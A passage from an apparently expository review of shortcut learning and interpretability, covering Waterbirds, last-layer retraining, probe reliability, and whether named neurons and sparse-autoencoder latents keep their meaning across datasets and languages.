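How much a network relies on a cue depends on the cue's predictivity (how often it indicates the right label) and its availability (how easily the network can extract it). Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) varied the two separately in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They made a cue more available by amplifying its values, or made the intended feature less available by passing it through extra nonlinear transformations.

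In one experiment, the intended feature predicted the label correctly 90% of the time and the cue 85%, but the cue was 64 times as large. Networks relied on the cue more than a statistically optimal classifier would, and deeper networks relied on it even more. Similarly, an image network shown pictures of two coloured shapes favoured the larger shape's colour, even when the smaller shape's colour predicted the label better.

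For very wide two-layer ReLU networks, and with several approximations, Hermann and colleagues derived how a feature's amplification trades off against its predictiveness. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product aμ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ is the distance of each class average from zero, in standard deviations. A feature that predicts the label 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that predicts it 85% of the time has μ = 1.04. By this formula, the less predictive feature has more influence once its amplification is more than about 1.24 times the other's.

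Hermann and colleagues also proved that, by their measure, linear networks lack this bias. Their result differs from the worked example because their two classes overlap, so a single linear boundary is best, and amplifying the cue doesn't change which one. In the worked example, many boundaries separate the classes perfectly, so training selects among them by the size of their weights, which depends on the size of the cue.

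### Equal test scores, different rules

If several rules fit the data equally well, chance can determine which one a network learns. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that score about equally on in-distribution tests but behave differently elsewhere.

"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" describes 50 copies of an image network, ResNet-50, that differed only in the random numbers used during training. Their accuracy averaged 75.9% on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary test was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated pictures.

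Language models varied in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of BERT, an older language model, and fine-tuned each 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The resulting models matched human judgements about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then tested whether each model rated a sentence about a doctor, for example, as closer to the same sentence about a man or about a woman, and compared these gender associations with the actual share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7, so some models relied on gender stereotypes much more than others.

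Simplicity bias may lead every copy of a model to learn the same shortcut when one cue is far easier to learn than the rest, as with the handwritten digits. When several rules are about equally easy, small differences in training can determine which one a copy learns, so an audit of one copy may not apply to another.

### When more data helps

Several 2026 papers examine whether a network that starts with a shortcut later learns the intended feature. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied a task in which the label depends on whether two inputs differ. Neither input is informative alone, but a third input, the cue, usually matches the label. They proved that a two-layer network learns the cue first and exponentially fast. If examples where the cue doesn't match the label are rare enough, the network's accuracy on them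 approaches zero, even when it has enough data to have learned the intended rule without the cue present.

LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the intended rule as well if counterexamples make up a fixed share of the data. It does not forget the cue, and separate groups of units encode the cue and the rule. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that, in another idealized setting, the network similarly learns the cue faster than the rule early in training.

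*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) offers a more hopeful theory, which predicts that the randomness of small batches favours the intended feature, while training on all the data at once favours shortcuts. LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof requires large batches, which contain little randomness, so the two results need not conflict. But Shah and colleagues also trained their networks on random batches, and the networks still did not use the complex features, so small batches are not a dependable remedy.

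Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict how much data a network needs before it abandons a shortcut. They treat learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels. With N examples, a rule costs

L + N × D

bits, where L is the length of the rule itself and D is the extra cost per example of its imperfect predictions. A simple cue has a low L and wins when N is small. The intended feature takes over at

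N = (L_intended − L_cue) / (D_cue − D_intended).

If the intended rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.1 bits per example, the switch comes at 100,000 examples.

Marty and colleagues tested this on pictures of handwritten digits in which colour and a watermark were also correlated with the label. Across their experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

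The formula also shows when more data will not help. If the cue is never wrong in training, using the intended feature instead removes no errors, so the model never switches to it. A complex cue can even displace the intended feature if it adds information, as the watermarks did by revealing which source a picture came from. In that experiment, reliance on the digit's shape peaked at an intermediate amount of data and then declined. More examples from the same sources can therefore strengthen a shortcut, so it matters whether the new data include cases where the cue fails.

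### What this predicts for probes

A linear probe is exactly the classifier in the worked example, so the theory of linear classifiers applies to it directly.

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a max-margin probe can give weight to other features even when the activations contain features of the concept that classify every example perfectly and are separate from the rest. This happens if the other features also predict the correct label on the examples nearest the boundary. Using them widens the margin without improving accuracy.

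Common training choices do not remove the model's reliance on the shortcut. Puli and colleagues found that it persisted when they penalized large weights. Stopping training early preserves the cue's initial lead. Rescaling the inputs can help if the cue's only advantage is its larger values, but in the worked example this only raises the flipped score from −0.8 to zero.

Probes also tend to have many inputs and few training examples. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 weights, so it can fit almost any labelling of 450 prompts. If the training set contains only a few hard negatives, the probe can memorize them by their incidental details, as the classifier did with the third number in the worked example.

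A probe that has learned a cue also distorts the deletion test for reliance. In the worked example, deleting the direction (0.1, 0.3) from the activations (1, 3) leaves (0, 0), so the intended feature and the cue disappear together. If the model's output then changes, the researcher cannot tell which one the model relied on. Kumar and colleagues found that repeated deletions could remove so much other information that a classifier using the activations did no better than chance.

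These results concern the probe. In the worked example, the intended feature is present and always correct, but the probe gives it too little weight. So when a probe fails on new data, the language model may still represent the concept correctly.

### What this predicts for features learned without labels

A feature that forms while a language model learns to predict the next word was never fitted to a human label, so the results about supervised classifiers do not apply to it directly. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, offer a theory of what such training produces. They assume that hidden concepts, such as topic or intent, generate the text. If the model predicts the next word perfectly and the text almost determines the concepts, then under some further conditions its final activations h for a text x satisfy

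h(x) ≈ A · log p(c | x) + b.

Here p(c | x) lists the probabilities of every combination of concepts given the text, and A and b are fixed. This would explain why linear probes can often read concepts from activations. But the concepts in the theory are whatever generates the text, and none of them has to match what annotators mean by "harm". The matrix A also mixes the concepts, so a single direction or unit may not correspond to just one concept.

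Even a feature that perfectly tracked the probability of harmful intent would respond to cues. If "bomb" were 100 times as common in texts with harmful intent as in other texts, the word should raise the log-odds by ln 100, or about 4.6. Other words could cancel this out. A model that has learned how often "bomb" signals harmful intent in its training text may misjudge a collection where the word is usually innocent.

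Next-word prediction plausibly teaches models to separate many concepts from their cues. The training text includes history lessons about bombs and instructions for killing a computer process, which share words like "bomb" and "kill" with threats but continue differently. A model that distinguishes them from threats predicts better, and in the account of Marty and colleagues, so much text can make even a complex distinction worth learning. They also suggest that training on varied data makes complex rules easier to learn later.

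However, cues such as a website's style or a typical phrase can also help predict what comes next, so training favours representing them alongside the concept. The theory therefore predicts only that the model's features track whatever helped prediction, and the feature a person finds and names "harm" may represent one of harm's cues rather than harm itself.

Chat models are also later trained on examples that people have chosen or rated, such as requests the model should refuse. This training fits the model itself to human judgements, which recreates the conditions for shortcuts. The fine-tuned copies of BERT show that learning from unlabelled text first does not prevent shortcuts.

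## Experiments with planted shortcuts

A classifier that fails to recognize a cow on a beach may have no internal feature for cows, or it may have one but give more weight to the missing grass. In most audits, researchers cannot tell these cases apart because they did not choose which cues the images contained. An experimenter can instead plant a shortcut in the training data, train a network on that data, and then search the network for the intended feature.

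### Waterbirds

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds, a widely used dataset of this kind. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of forests, lakes and oceans. The classifier has to distinguish waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background.

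| Group | Training images | Accuracy of a background-only rule |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 100% |
| All | 4,795 | 95% |

Average accuracy hides the rule's failure on the two minority groups because it weights each group by its share of the training images. A classifier that misclassifies every waterbird on land loses only 1.2 percentage points. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst.

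Sagawa and colleagues started from a ResNet-50 that had already learned to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled pictures. Researchers call this earlier stage pretraining. They then trained the network on Waterbirds in two ways. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images. The alternative protects the worst group by minimising

max over groups g of (average loss on group g).

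During training, this method gives more weight to groups with a high loss, so every training image needs a group label.

| Setting | Ordinary training: average | Ordinary training: worst group | Worst-group training: average | Worst-group training: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass through the data | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| 300 passes | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
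| Best settings found | 97.0% | 63.7% | 93.5% | 91.4% |

After one pass through the training data, the ordinary network behaved much like the background-only rule. This fits Nagarajan and colleagues' account, in which the common examples dominate early training. After 300 passes, the network classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but only 60% of the test images in its worst group. It had apparently memorized many of the exceptions. A strong penalty on large weights made memorizing harder, and the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training fell to 21.3%.

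The best result from worst-group training shows that the network can learn to classify mainly by the bird, although its average accuracy was 3.5 points lower. It does not show whether the ordinarily trained network also had a usable feature for the bird.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, then replaced only its last layer, which computes a weighted sum of 2,048 activations. They fitted the new weights by logistic regression on about 500 other images, with equal numbers from each of the four combinations of bird type and background. The new layer is in effect a linear probe trained on data where the background does not predict the label.

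Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above the best result of Sagawa and colleagues. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, as expected when a classifier stops using a cue that is usually right.

When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained every layer from scratch on the same 500 images, worst-group accuracy was only 35.6%, so the new layer did not simply learn about birds from those images. They also tested, without retraining, a network whose training images had included no minority groups. Its accuracy on its worst group was 38.4% with natural backgrounds and 94% with plain grey ones. Its original last layer was therefore already using the bird, but a conflicting background could outweigh it. The score for a whole image was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone, much like w₁a + w₂c in the worked example.

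Background can also cause errors without being a shortcut. A network trained only on birds against grey backgrounds had no background cue to learn, yet its worst-group accuracy on natural backgrounds was 75.2%, close to the 73.8% of a network trained on the standard Waterbirds mixture in the same experiment. Unfamiliar backgrounds can evidently reduce accuracy about as much as a misleading cue does, so a low score on mixed backgrounds does not by itself show that a network learned a shortcut.

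Much of the information about birds came from pretraining, as a comparison of four networks shows:

| Network | Worst group before retraining the last layer | Worst group after |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, then trained on Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| Pretrained, then trained on Waterbirds without the minority groups | 31.9% | 89.9% |
| Pretrained only | none | 88.7% |
| Trained on Waterbirds only | 6.9% | 53.9% |

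The pretrained network's features were already good enough to classify birds well before it was trained on any Waterbirds images. Without pretraining, the retrained classifier did barely better than chance on its worst group. The Waterbirds result therefore mainly shows that training with a shortcut did not erase a feature the network already had.

With enough data, a network can also learn the intended feature from a training set that contains a shortcut. In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs show blond men, so gender helps predict hair color. A network trained on CelebA from scratch had a worst-group accuracy of 39.8%, and retraining its last layer raised this to 85.0%.

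Kirichenko and colleagues tried the same method on BERT, an older language model. One task was to detect toxic online comments, and the planted cue was the mention of a group such as women or Muslims. When every toxic training comment contained such a mention and no other training comment did, BERT's worst-group accuracy was 8.4%. A new last layer raised it to 66.5%. BERT had therefore represented something about toxicity beyond the mention of a group, although 66.5% is modest for a yes-or-no question.

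In other cases, the last layer accounts for only part of the problem. ImageNet classifiers tend to rely on texture more than people do. On pictures whose shape and texture belong to different objects, an ordinary ResNet-50 chose the shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining the last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such pictures gave 81.4%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, extended last-layer retraining to medical data and found that it can help the worst group but leaves the classifier susceptible to spurious correlations.

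### When an easy feature suppresses a harder one

Sometimes the network barely represents the intended feature. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) gave a five-layer network inputs of 32 binary digits. The first 16 digits carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract, and the other 16 carried a hard feature that depends on how the digits combine. The hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, and they varied how often the easy one did.

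The network could learn the hard feature, since it relied on that feature when the easy one was a poor predictor. But when the easy feature was right 80% of the time, the network preferred it, even though the hard feature would have been right more often.

Hermann and Lampinen then trained linear classifiers on the network's last hidden layer. The classifiers could decode the easy feature fairly well even when it was useless for the task, but they could decode the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it. Nonlinear classifiers did little better. Classifiers could still decode the value of a single digit from an unused half of the input about 80% of the time, so the network had kept some of the information needed to compute the hard feature without combining it.

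Image networks showed a milder version of this effect. When an object's shape and colour both determined the label, the researchers could read the colour from the trained network's activations almost perfectly, but the shape much less well. In some layers, the shape was harder to read than before training. The network favoured whichever feature was easier to read before training, which suggests that the preference can be predicted from the untrained network.

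Kirichenko and colleagues tested the limits of their result on Shah and colleagues' images, which pair a handwritten digit with a car or a truck. When the digit matched the vehicle in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new last layer could identify the vehicle almost as well as a network trained on vehicles alone. When the digit always matched, the new layer did only about as well as a control layer fitted to a network that had learned only digits, which reached 61% accuracy on its worst group. The network had therefore learned little or nothing about vehicles from those training images.

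Their experiment with coloured digits shows a more gradual change. A small network had to sort digits into five classes, each usually with its own colour. When colour was not linked to class, the network's worst-group accuracy was 94.5%.

| Share of training images with the usual colour | Worst group before retraining | Worst group after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
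| 99.5% | 0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0% | 77.3% |

When colour matched the digit in 95% of examples, the network relied heavily on colour but still represented the digit about as well as it could. The new layer recovered less as exceptions became rarer, but a classifier with a worst-group accuracy of zero can still contain most of the information needed to do the task.

Exceptions to the cue therefore seem to help a network learn the intended feature, but they do not guarantee that it will. Hermann and Lampinen's easy feature was wrong in a fifth of cases and still suppressed the hard one. However, their hard feature was wrong in a tenth of cases, which made it less useful to learn than a vehicle that always determines the label. Their network was also small and trained on only 256 examples.

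### Where the cue is and whether it matters

A network can represent a cue that its classifier ignores, just as it can represent a bird that its classifier underuses. *Representation Is Not Reliance*, a paper in the 2026 programme of the machine-learning conference ICML, examines this in image networks. The researchers used an automated method to find visual patterns that a network trained on data with a shortcut might be using. These patterns predicted the label on biased data but stopped predicting it when the bias changed.

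The researchers then looked for the same patterns in a network trained without the bias. The patterns were still distinct there, and they became predictive again when the researchers restored the biased data. In the shortcut-trained network, the patterns could be traced through most layers and faded only at the end, where the network pools information from across the image. Deliberately weakening the patterns changed what the network relied on.

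Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, examined how the layer affects such an intervention. They ran an image through a classifier twice, once with a cue and once without it. At one layer at a time, they took the activations at the cue's position in the first run and replaced them with those from the second. They measured the result as

share of the effect undone = (score with cue − score after replacement) / (score with cue − score without cue).

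A value near 1 means the replacement removed the cue's influence, and a value near 0 means it changed little. In tests that included Waterbirds, traces of the cue spread to other positions before the replacement stopped working. It stopped working in later layers because the cue's influence no longer depended on its original position. A researcher who tried the replacement only in those layers could wrongly conclude that the classifier had not used the cue.

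How easily someone can remove a shortcut may also depend on whether the network stores it separately from the concept. Singh (2026) tested this in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, a paper from a student workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Singh trained two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. In one experiment, negative reviews were in capital letters and positive ones in lower case. In another, positive reviews began with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:".

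Singh fitted one probe for the sentiment, with weights w_c, and one for the shortcut, with weights w_s. The measure of entanglement is the absolute cosine of the angle between them:

|w_c · w_s| / (‖w_c‖ ‖w_s‖).

The measure is 0 when the directions are perpendicular and 1 when they lie along the same line. When 99% of the training reviews contained the shortcut, the values for capital letters were 0.28 in Llama and 0.23 in Gemma. The values for the speaker labels were below 0.01, although a probe could read the labels almost perfectly.

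Capital letters also affected accuracy more. Accuracy was 30 to 37 points lower on reviews without the shortcut than on reviews with it, compared with 12 to 14 points for the speaker labels. But a 12-point drop is still substantial, given that the speaker-label direction was almost perpendicular to the concept direction. A low cosine does not rule out reliance on a shortcut, because a classifier can add two perpendicular directions, as the one in the worked example did.

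Singh also reports that penalizing entanglement during training helped with capital letters and with a shortcut based on shared words, but not with the speaker labels. These results deserve little weight because the four reported improvements are all exactly 10.0 percentage points, which is unlikely across two models and two tasks, and because the extra curves in the charts presented as repeat runs are labeled "illustrative".

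*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) compares training methods that direct a network towards the relevant part of an image. The comparison suggests that reliance on a shortcut is easiest to reduce when the shortcut can be isolated from the object. A background, for example, is easier to isolate than the object's colour.

A stronger intervention worked even when the training data contained no exceptions. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, used a version of Waterbirds in which bird and background always matched. They began with DINOv2, a network pretrained on a large collection of unlabelled images, and identified a direction in its activations that represented the background. During training, they measured how much the output depended on that direction and added the square of this effect to the loss:

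total loss = task loss + λ × average of (effect of the background direction)².

The number λ sets the penalty's strength. With the penalty, worst-group accuracy reached its maximum. The training images could not have taught the network to prefer the bird, so that preference came from the researchers' choice of direction. The network's ability to recognize the bird came at least partly from pretraining.

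Fel and colleagues also found that deleting a direction may not remove the cue. After some deletions, a linear probe could no longer detect the background, but a classifier that used squares and products of activations could. This is another weakness of using deletion to test for reliance.

### Scale and broad pretraining

In experiments by Kirichenko and colleagues, pretraining on ImageNet raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 6.9% to 74.9% under ordinary training. It also provided features that a new last layer could use to reach even higher accuracy. Pretraining on more varied data might therefore remove shortcuts altogether.

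CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, seemed to support that hope. It learns from captioned images and can classify a new image by comparing it with written descriptions of the possible classes. On sketches and other unusual pictures, it lost much less accuracy than ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

CLIP does poorly on Waterbirds. In *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024) report an average accuracy of 84.2% and a worst-group accuracy of 35.2% for a large version of CLIP not trained on the dataset. When they added likely backgrounds to the written descriptions, worst-group accuracy rose to 50.3%, so backgrounds probably caused some of the errors. The class names may have caused others, since few internet captions would call a sparrow a "landbird".

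Training CLIP further on a narrower task can create new shortcuts. Păduraru and colleagues used an image generator to test a version of CLIP that they had trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. It correctly labelled all 1,000 generated pictures of a peafowl. When the pictures also showed firemen, it labelled 5.3% of them "peafowl" and 93.4% "fire truck".

This error is partly understandable, because the classifier had to choose one label for a picture with two subjects, and firemen usually accompany fire trucks. But the label "peafowl" was available and correct. In another test, the pictures showed a man reading a newspaper with a Mexican hairless dog in his lap. The classifier labeled 36.6% of them "crossword" and identified the dog in only 0.9%, compared with 47.5% of pictures that showed the dog alone.

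Models that control robots from camera images and written instructions can also learn shortcuts. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes how such a model can learn to follow a visual cue when each cue always accompanies the same instruction in training. The proposed test pairs each instruction with the cue for a different task and counts how often the robot attempts the task that matches the cue.

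Language models with broad pretraining can also pick up a shortcut from a small set of new examples. In Singh's experiments, Llama judged 93.2% of normally typed reviews correctly after training on 2,000 reviews without the capital-letter shortcut. When 99% of the training reviews had the shortcut, it judged 49.0% correctly. Llama had almost certainly seen enough text in pretraining to represent sentiment, but the later training rewarded it for relying on the capitals.

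None of these comparisons isolates the effect of scale, because the training data and the task changed along with the model. Earlier evidence is mixed. Xiao and colleagues found that more accurate image networks tended to depend less on the background, while Hermann and colleagues found that deeper networks relied more on an easily available cue. Broad pretraining makes a network more likely to represent the intended feature, but whether a classifier built on that network uses the feature still depends on the classifier's training data.

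### When nobody knows the cue

All the successful repairs on Waterbirds depended on knowing that the background was the cue. Worst-group training needs a background label for every training image, last-layer retraining needs a balanced set, and Fel and colleagues' penalty needs a direction for the background. Even methods that train without these labels usually need them later, because researchers choose the methods' settings by checking worst-group accuracy on labelled data, as Kirichenko and colleagues point out.

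An approximate guess at the cue can achieve much of the method's improvement, but someone must still think of an attribute close to the real cue. Sagawa and colleagues repeated their CelebA experiment with lipstick as a substitute for gender and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses. Accuracy on the worst of the original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when the method used gender and 37.8% under ordinary training.

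Balancing the known groups can also leave variation within them. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed which bird species made up a minority group in Waterbirds. Most existing methods then had notably lower worst-group accuracy, although the classes (waterbird and landbird) and the kinds of background stayed the same. On coloured digits, a similar change substantially reduced the accuracy of last-layer retraining.

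Some methods look for cues without a list of known groups. Păduraru and colleagues start each class's weights at CLIP's representation of the class name, train them on the dataset, and check which other phrases the weights have moved towards. This method found the link between firemen and fire trucks, and it needs no counterexamples in the data. But the candidate phrases come from automatic captions of the images, so the method can find only cues that a caption would mention. It would probably miss the faint differences that identified a hospital in most regions of an X-ray.

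*ICON decomposition* (2026) splits the variation in a layer's activations into the share explained by each concept on a list, the share explained by the outcome, and an unexplained remainder. A large remainder may mean that the list is incomplete, but it does not identify what is missing or show that the network relies on it.

Planted shortcuts are also simpler than many real ones. Waterbirds has one main cue, the background, which is separate from the bird, and biologists can say which birds are waterbirds. In a dataset of harmful and harmless requests, the two groups may differ in vocabulary, length, topic and source at once. Someone training a "harm" probe can balance the alarming words across the two groups, but the probe may still learn any of the other differences.

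## Whether named internal features keep their meaning on new data

In the experiments with planted shortcuts, researchers first chose a label, such as "waterbird", and then checked what the network used to predict it. When researchers instead name a neuron or latent after reading texts that activate it, the name may fit only the kind of text they read. Neutral names such as "living room" or "starts with b" are good test cases because people agree about which texts fit them.

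### One neuron with three apparent meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran 624,712 sentences through BERT and recorded the 768 activations of its final layer for each one. The sentences came from questions on the website Quora, passages in a Wikipedia question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels.

The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". The top Wikipedia sentences began with a date and reported a historical event. The top sentences from novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Anyone who had looked at only one collection could have given the neuron a plausible name that did not fit the other two.

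The researchers then measured how common this was. Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences, looking for a pattern without knowing how the sentences had been chosen.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Highest score along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
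| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

These neurons showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections, whereas a neuron with one stable meaning would show the same pattern in all of them.

Random directions produced patterns as readily as neurons did, so a clear pattern in the top examples is weak evidence that a neuron stands for a concept. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to BERT giving similar sentences similar activations. As a result, the sentences that rank highest along any direction are often close together and share a topic. Each collection also occupies its own region of the activation space, so the top sentences along the same direction cover different topics in different collections. The annotators also contributed to the illusion. One reported 23 patterns in 24 directions, and another reported 23 in 40.

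### Directions that work everywhere and directions that don't

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which BERT might represent a concept such as mathematics:

- As a global concept, mathematics has a direction that works throughout the activation space. Moving along it from any starting point leads to more and more sentences about mathematics.
- As a dataset-level concept, it has a direction that works only in the region occupied by one collection.
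- As a local concept, it has no direction. Sentences about mathematics form clusters, but no single line leads towards them.

To look for global directions, the researchers sorted each collection's sentences into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often each of 915 tokens appeared in each group. If a token became steadily more or less common across the five groups, the neuron might track something related to that token. Chance alone would produce such a trend in 2/5!, or 1.7%, of cases.

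Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of the neuron–token pairs had a steady trend. Only about 1.6% had the same trend in all four collections, but that is well above the 0.06% or so expected if the trends in the four collections were independent. So BERT does have some global directions. The tokens that most often had consistent trends were common ones, such as "can", "is" and "she", which suggests that the stable directions may have more to do with grammar and style than with subjects like songs or battles.

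Image networks have the same problem. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) named 123 neurons in a scene-recognition network twice, using a different collection of labelled pictures each time. For 60 neurons, the two names were very different. Neuron 239, for example, was named "pool table" using one collection and "horse" using the other.

They also fitted two directions for each of 32 concepts, one on each collection. The directions detected their concepts well within their own collections, with average AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.88, but the average cosine between the two directions for the same concept was below 0.1. This means that the direction for a concept such as *box* depends heavily on the pictures used to find it. The two directions could still agree about new pictures, because two probes can use different information and give the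 same answers.

### A latent for "living room" that misses the French phrase

Sparse autoencoders are meant to find features that are easier to interpret than single neurons. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested the autoencoders' latents on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly using Gemma-2-9B. For eight tasks, they also used test data that differed systematically from the training data, such as text in another language or text with historical figures replaced by cartoon characters. Probes built from latents often did worse on the shifted data than ordinary linear probes on the raw activations.

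One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence. A latent whose automatically generated description mentioned living rooms and parlors had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the sentences into French. They then tried the phrase in 15 other languages. The latent responded most strongly to the English phrase and did not respond to the French one at all.

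A probe that combines several latents could fail on French because it includes latents that happened to correlate with the phrase in the training sentences, or because the relevant latent itself responds only to English. Kantamneni and colleagues tried to separate these explanations on three tasks. For each task, they took the eight latents that differed most between positive and negative examples, had one language model describe them, and had another rank the descriptions by relevance. They then dropped the least relevant latents.

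Irrelevant latents probably did not cause most of the failure, because dropping them did not restore most of the lost performance. Dropping them raised the AUROC by only 0.024 on the living-room task, roughly 6% of what the probe had lost in French. The gain was 0.052 on a second task, and there was no improvement on the third.

The pruning test relied on the latents' written descriptions, so its ranking may not reflect which latents were useful. The latent ranked least relevant to living rooms, described as being about laboratory equipment, had the highest AUROC of the eight on the French sentences, at 0.65. But the living-room latent was plainly relevant regardless of the ranking, and it still failed in French.

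### Too broad a label, or the wrong one

The label "living room" is too broad for this latent, which roughly tracks the English phrase. Unlike a cow detector that relies on grass, the latent responds to actual mentions of living rooms, not to an incidental cue.

Another latent in the same study fired mostly on full stops and other punctuation, yet it separated text written by ChatGPT from text written by people with an AUROC of 0.82. It could do this because the AI texts in that dataset more often ended with a full stop, and the human texts with a space. An ordinary probe had picked up the same cue. Someone might have named the latent "AI-written", and that label would have been spurious even though nothing was wrong with the latent as a detector of punctuation.

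The two mistakes lead to different errors on new data. A feature that is narrower than its label misses cases but need not raise false alarms. If it never fires on the new data, its AUROC is 0.5, no better than guessing. A feature that tracks a correlated cue can make both kinds of error, and its AUROC can fall below 0.5. If people and ChatGPT swapped punctuation habits, the second latent's AUROC would go from 0.82 to 0.18. A latent labelled "harm" that fired only on English requests would miss harmful requests in French, whereas one that tracked alarming words would also flag harmless questions.

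A more precise label, or an additional latent for the missing cases, can correct a label that is too broad, but correcting a spurious label requires new data in which the cue and the concept don't always occur together.

Automatic descriptions can hide either mistake. One latent identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its description mentioned the names of researchers and scientific authors. Another, described as responding to mathematical or programming notation, scored about 0.99 on three different news-classification tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues attribute this to the length of the texts.

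A latent can also fit a concept better than the human labels do, so a disagreement between them is sometimes due to an error in the labels. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one latent fired on many sentences that people had labelled grammatical but that looked ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with the dataset's labels on 25% of a sample of 1,000 sentences. Where the vote and the labels differed, the latent agreed with the vote more often than an ordinary probe did. That comparison somewhat favours the latent, because the probe learned directly from the faulty labels.

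### Other languages and larger models

The living-room latent is one example, but *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) compares many latents across languages. It uses Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A fixed rule converts one script into the other without changing the meaning. Latents whose labels described a meaning missed that meaning up to four times as often in Serbian as in reworded English, and more often in Cyrillic than in Latin script. The gap grew in deeper layers.

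The same experiment also found that meaning carries over in part. The researchers took the latents active for either of two versions of a text and calculated the share active for both. This share averaged 0.39 across languages, scripts and wordings, compared with 0.13 for a random baseline. The model therefore seems to have features that respond to meaning across languages, even though many individual labels overstate what their latents respond to.

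A larger language model may not solve the problem. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* compares latents from autoencoders trained on two Llama models, one with 70 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. The autoencoders had the same design and learned from the same kind of chat conversations. The larger model's latents were better than the smaller model's at classifying texts that resembled those conversations, but about equally good on other texts.

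A feature that appears in many languages may not have the same effect in all of them. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) examines translation-related features in Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models. Of the 22 that passed a strict discovery test, only one had robust effects across languages when the researchers intervened on it.

### Recognizing questions that have no answer

Abstract concepts can take different forms in different tasks, even within one language. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, studied whether Gemma 2 represents "answerability", meaning whether the information given is enough to answer a question.

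They searched for latents using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of passages and questions. Some of the questions have an answer in the passage and others do not. On new SQuAD examples, the best latents were about 80% accurate and a linear probe about 90%. The researchers then tried both on four other datasets:

- Short equations, some of which contained a variable with no given value. Several latents and the probe did well.
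- Another set of passages and questions in the style of SQuAD. A few latents matched the probe.
- Questions about the age of a named person, who was either a well-known actor or made up. A few latents did fairly well, but the probe did badly.
- Yes-or-no questions about a passage. The latents did badly.

These results came from layer 31. At layer 20, both methods generally did worse.

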